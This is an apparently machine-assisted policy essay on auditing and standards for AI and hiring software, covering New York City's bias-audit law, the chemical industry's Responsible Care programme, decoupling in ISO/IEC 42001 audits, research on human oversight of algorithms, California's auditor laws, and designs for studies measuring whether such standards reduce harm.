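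### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use such software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

Five months later, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

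The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers that posted no audit broke the law. The law covers software only if its output outweighs every other factor in the decision or can overrule a person's conclusion, and each employer judges this for itself. Two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. An employer that posted nothing might not use such software, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

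Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. The fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit with bad figures might help someone bring one.

The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's enforcement agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is the same problem of null compliance that the students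 faced. The agency has since promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The published audits also have problems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024. Each audit must report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no pass mark.

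Missing data can make this ratio misleading. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 50 of the men and 42 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.42 divided by 0.5, or 0.84. Now suppose another 20 women left the question about their sex blank, and the software selected only two of them. Across all 120 women the ratio is 0.73, but the auditor would still report 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8 in this way.

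Wright and colleagues conclude that gaps like these prevent researchers from telling whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

### Chemical companies under a code without sanctions

The US chemical industry provides better evidence on harm because someone was measuring it. The industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the accident at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no limits on pollution, so a company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

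King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that plants had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. In the simpler analyses, members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. But members did not improve faster in any of the analyses.

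This does not prove that the programme failed. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The programme may also have helped companies outside it. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards non-members. If so, comparing them with members would understate the programme's benefits.

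Still, the most likely explanation for the members' slow progress is that nobody outside could check on or punish them. King and Lenox contrast this with the US nuclear industry, whose own inspection body twice reported its findings about a plant to the government regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. That industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so sanctions may not explain all of its success.

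Responsible Care later changed to include mandatory compliance and auditing, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credits his research with directly helping the programme improve.

Frontier safety frameworks resemble the early version of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme. The chemical association couldn't enforce its members' commitments, but California can now enforce the frameworks that developers publish.

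### A certificate on the wall

Sociologists use the term *decoupling* for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily work. The restaurant chain could have a certificate and a written approval policy while its managers go on clicking "approve" without reading. This can happen without dishonesty, because head office may sincerely believe in the policy and never have seen how managers work during a busy shift.

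Decoupling also makes it harder to tell good companies from bad ones. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". Without a standard, customers might notice that one chain takes more care than another, but once both have the same certificate, the careless chain looks as safe as the careful one.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines how an organisation manages its AI. It can confirm that a company has a procedure for managers to approve orders without showing that any manager would catch a bad one. An auditor who reads only documents the company has prepared is unlikely to notice if managers miss bad orders, so the auditor needs records that the company didn't prepare for the audit.

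| What the chain shows | What an auditor could compare it with | A sign of decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that managers approve orders above €500 | Suppliers' invoices above €500 | Large orders with no approval |
| A log of approvals | How long each request stayed open, and some planted bad requests | Forty approvals in two minutes, including the planted ones |
| A list of agents and their permissions | Active accounts on suppliers' websites | Agents that aren't on the list, or that use managers' passwords |
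| Training certificates | Private conversations with kitchen managers | Managers who don't know how to stop the agent |

If the auditor picks 50 approvals from the chain's file and looks for the matching invoices, everything will probably match, because the file contains only orders that somebody approved. Starting from the invoices and looking for the matching approvals would reveal the orders that nobody approved.

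The auditor could also compare the logs from before and after certification. If the chain's spending limits, permissions and refusals are the same in both, the standard probably changed nothing. But this alone doesn't prove decoupling, since a chain that already worked well would have had little to change.

### Following a rule that doesn't work

An organisation can also follow a standard faithfully and get little from it if the standard requires something people can't do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen relied on the discretion of officials, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

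An agency can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click a button. Discretion to overrule an algorithm is more substantial, but Green reviewed the research on how people use it and found that they tend to both trust and overrule algorithms at the wrong times. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. None of the seven documents that called for "meaningful" oversight defined it precisely.

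Some evidence is more favourable. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Green acknowledges this result but concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't oversee algorithms reliably.

How far this applies to AI agents is uncertain. Most of Green's examples concern predictions, which are hard to assess at the time, as when a judge must decide whether a defendant is likely to commit another crime. A restaurant manager can see at once that 400 kilograms of butter is too much, so approving an agent's actions may work better than Green's cases suggest, if requests are rare enough that managers don't approve them out of habit. The older evidence applies more directly to agents that rank job applicants.

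Green's other criticism is that, when the rule fails, having a human overseer makes a faulty algorithm easier to defend and gives the agency someone junior to blame. A weak safeguard can therefore be worse than none if the agency would otherwise have rejected the algorithm.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and then submit the justification for public review and approval. Public review of every tool would be slow, and it is unclear which public would review a company's purchase of a scheduling agent. The demand for evidence is easier to carry over to a standard, which could require providers to report the results of tests with planted errors.

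### Who will check, and against what?

California's SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Under the final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, no AI developer has to hire one. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. This condition removes the most direct financial incentive to favour the company, but a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

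A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. The public can report misconduct. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version, according to the official summary, bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit.

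Illinois is due to begin audits in 2028. At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it has the same weakness as early Responsible Care, although the external auditor is an improvement. How much the auditor improves oversight will depend largely on who chooses the auditor and who sees the findings.

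AI auditors have no equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. An earlier version of SB 813 would have required a state commission to write such standards, with a minimum level for legal compliance and an advanced level for safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the version that passed, each applicant to be a verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the state considers existing standards when it decides which applicants to designate. Two verifiers could therefore test the same model differently, and a developer could hire whichever seemed easier to satisfy.

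New York City's rules leave a similar gap. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they let the auditor, or a standards body, decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, arguing that a registry without objective standards would produce inconsistent audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal, which summarises public meetings. The Chamber represents businesses that would rather not pay for audits, but it is right that objective standards are missing. Waiting might not produce them, though, since auditors learn what to look for partly by doing audits. The registry's late start leaves some time to agree on methods.

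For now, an auditor could check whether a developer follows its own framework. This would expose broken promises, but it would also reward developers for promising little. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 would mostly test management processes, and a named benchmark would soon be out of date. A better basis for audits would be a short list of common duties with a measured result for each, such as the share of planted errors that staff caught.

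Some proposals would also grade audits by level of assurance, as accountants already do. In a limited review, accountants report that they noticed nothing wrong, while a full audit requires enough testing to support a positive opinion. A low-level AI audit might consist of reading policies and interviewing managers, and a high-level one might include the raw logs and independent tests of the model. Such levels would stop a company from presenting a two-day visit as a thorough investigation. But they describe how thoroughly the auditor checked, so they can't replace an agreement on what counts as good enough.

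### The case for standards all the same

Much of the criticism of these schemes depends on standards for reporting. King and Lenox could compare 1,500 firms only because US law made plants report the same chemicals in the same way. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits because the city had defined the impact ratio. The comparison still took them hundreds of hours, partly because the city had not set a file format or collected the audits in one place. A common definition of an agent incident would likewise make incident reports easier to compare.

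Shared terms also help people who don't read studies. If a supplier and a restaurant chain mean the same thing by "human approval", they can require it in a contract and later settle whether the chain complied.

A standard may also help the weakest organisations most. A large AI company has staff who can design controls, but a restaurant may not know that its agent should have a separate account. King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, so the programme reached many of the companies with the most room to improve. But it did not make them improve faster, which is a good reason to combine a minimum requirement with checks. Outside auditors check companies certified to ISO 9001, but Levine and Toffel still found mixed results on injuries.

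### A study that could show an effect on harm

A useful test would randomise when organisations adopt a standard. If 1,500 companies agreed to adopt a standard for overseeing agents, researchers could randomly choose half to start now and half to start in a year. During that year, they could compare the two groups to estimate the standard's effect. Random selection matters because companies that volunteer to go first may already be more careful or, as in the chemical industry, have more problems to fix.

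If researchers can't assign adoption dates, they can compare changes over time. Suppose incidents fall from 10 to 6 per 100 companies among early adopters and from 10 to 9 among later adopters over the same period. The estimated effect is three fewer incidents per 100 companies, because the early adopters' rate would probably have fallen by one anyway. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which researchers can partly check by comparing their trends in several earlier years.

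Testing whether a standard improves oversight requires someone other than the companies to record incidents. A company that adopts a standard usually starts keeping better logs, so it will find more of its own mistakes and may look more dangerous than before. Better logging would have less effect on insurers' claims, suppliers' disputes and banks' records of reversed payments, although these would miss harms that cost nobody money.

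The study also has to be large. If 6% of companies have a serious incident each year and the standard halves this, researchers need about 750 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Such a study is feasible for restaurants or hiring software but impossible for frontier developers, because only a dozen or so have safety frameworks. Much of the evidence on frontier developers will have to come from detailed investigations of incidents and near misses.

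Planting errors is a quicker way to test the narrower question of whether the practice works. If approvers catch 50% of bad requests without the standard and 70% with it, about 90 planted requests in each group would be enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more if the same person handles several of them. This test can't show that the standard reduces harm, but a standard that fails it is unlikely to prevent much harm.

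Researchers could also use the EU's new timetable to test whether a standard improves oversight, because hiring tools launched just before 2 December 2027 may be exempt from duties that apply to those launched just after. The comparison would be imperfect, since companies with weak products have the most reason to launch early. Researchers would also need records of how both groups of tools treat applicants, and would have to start collecting them before the deadline.
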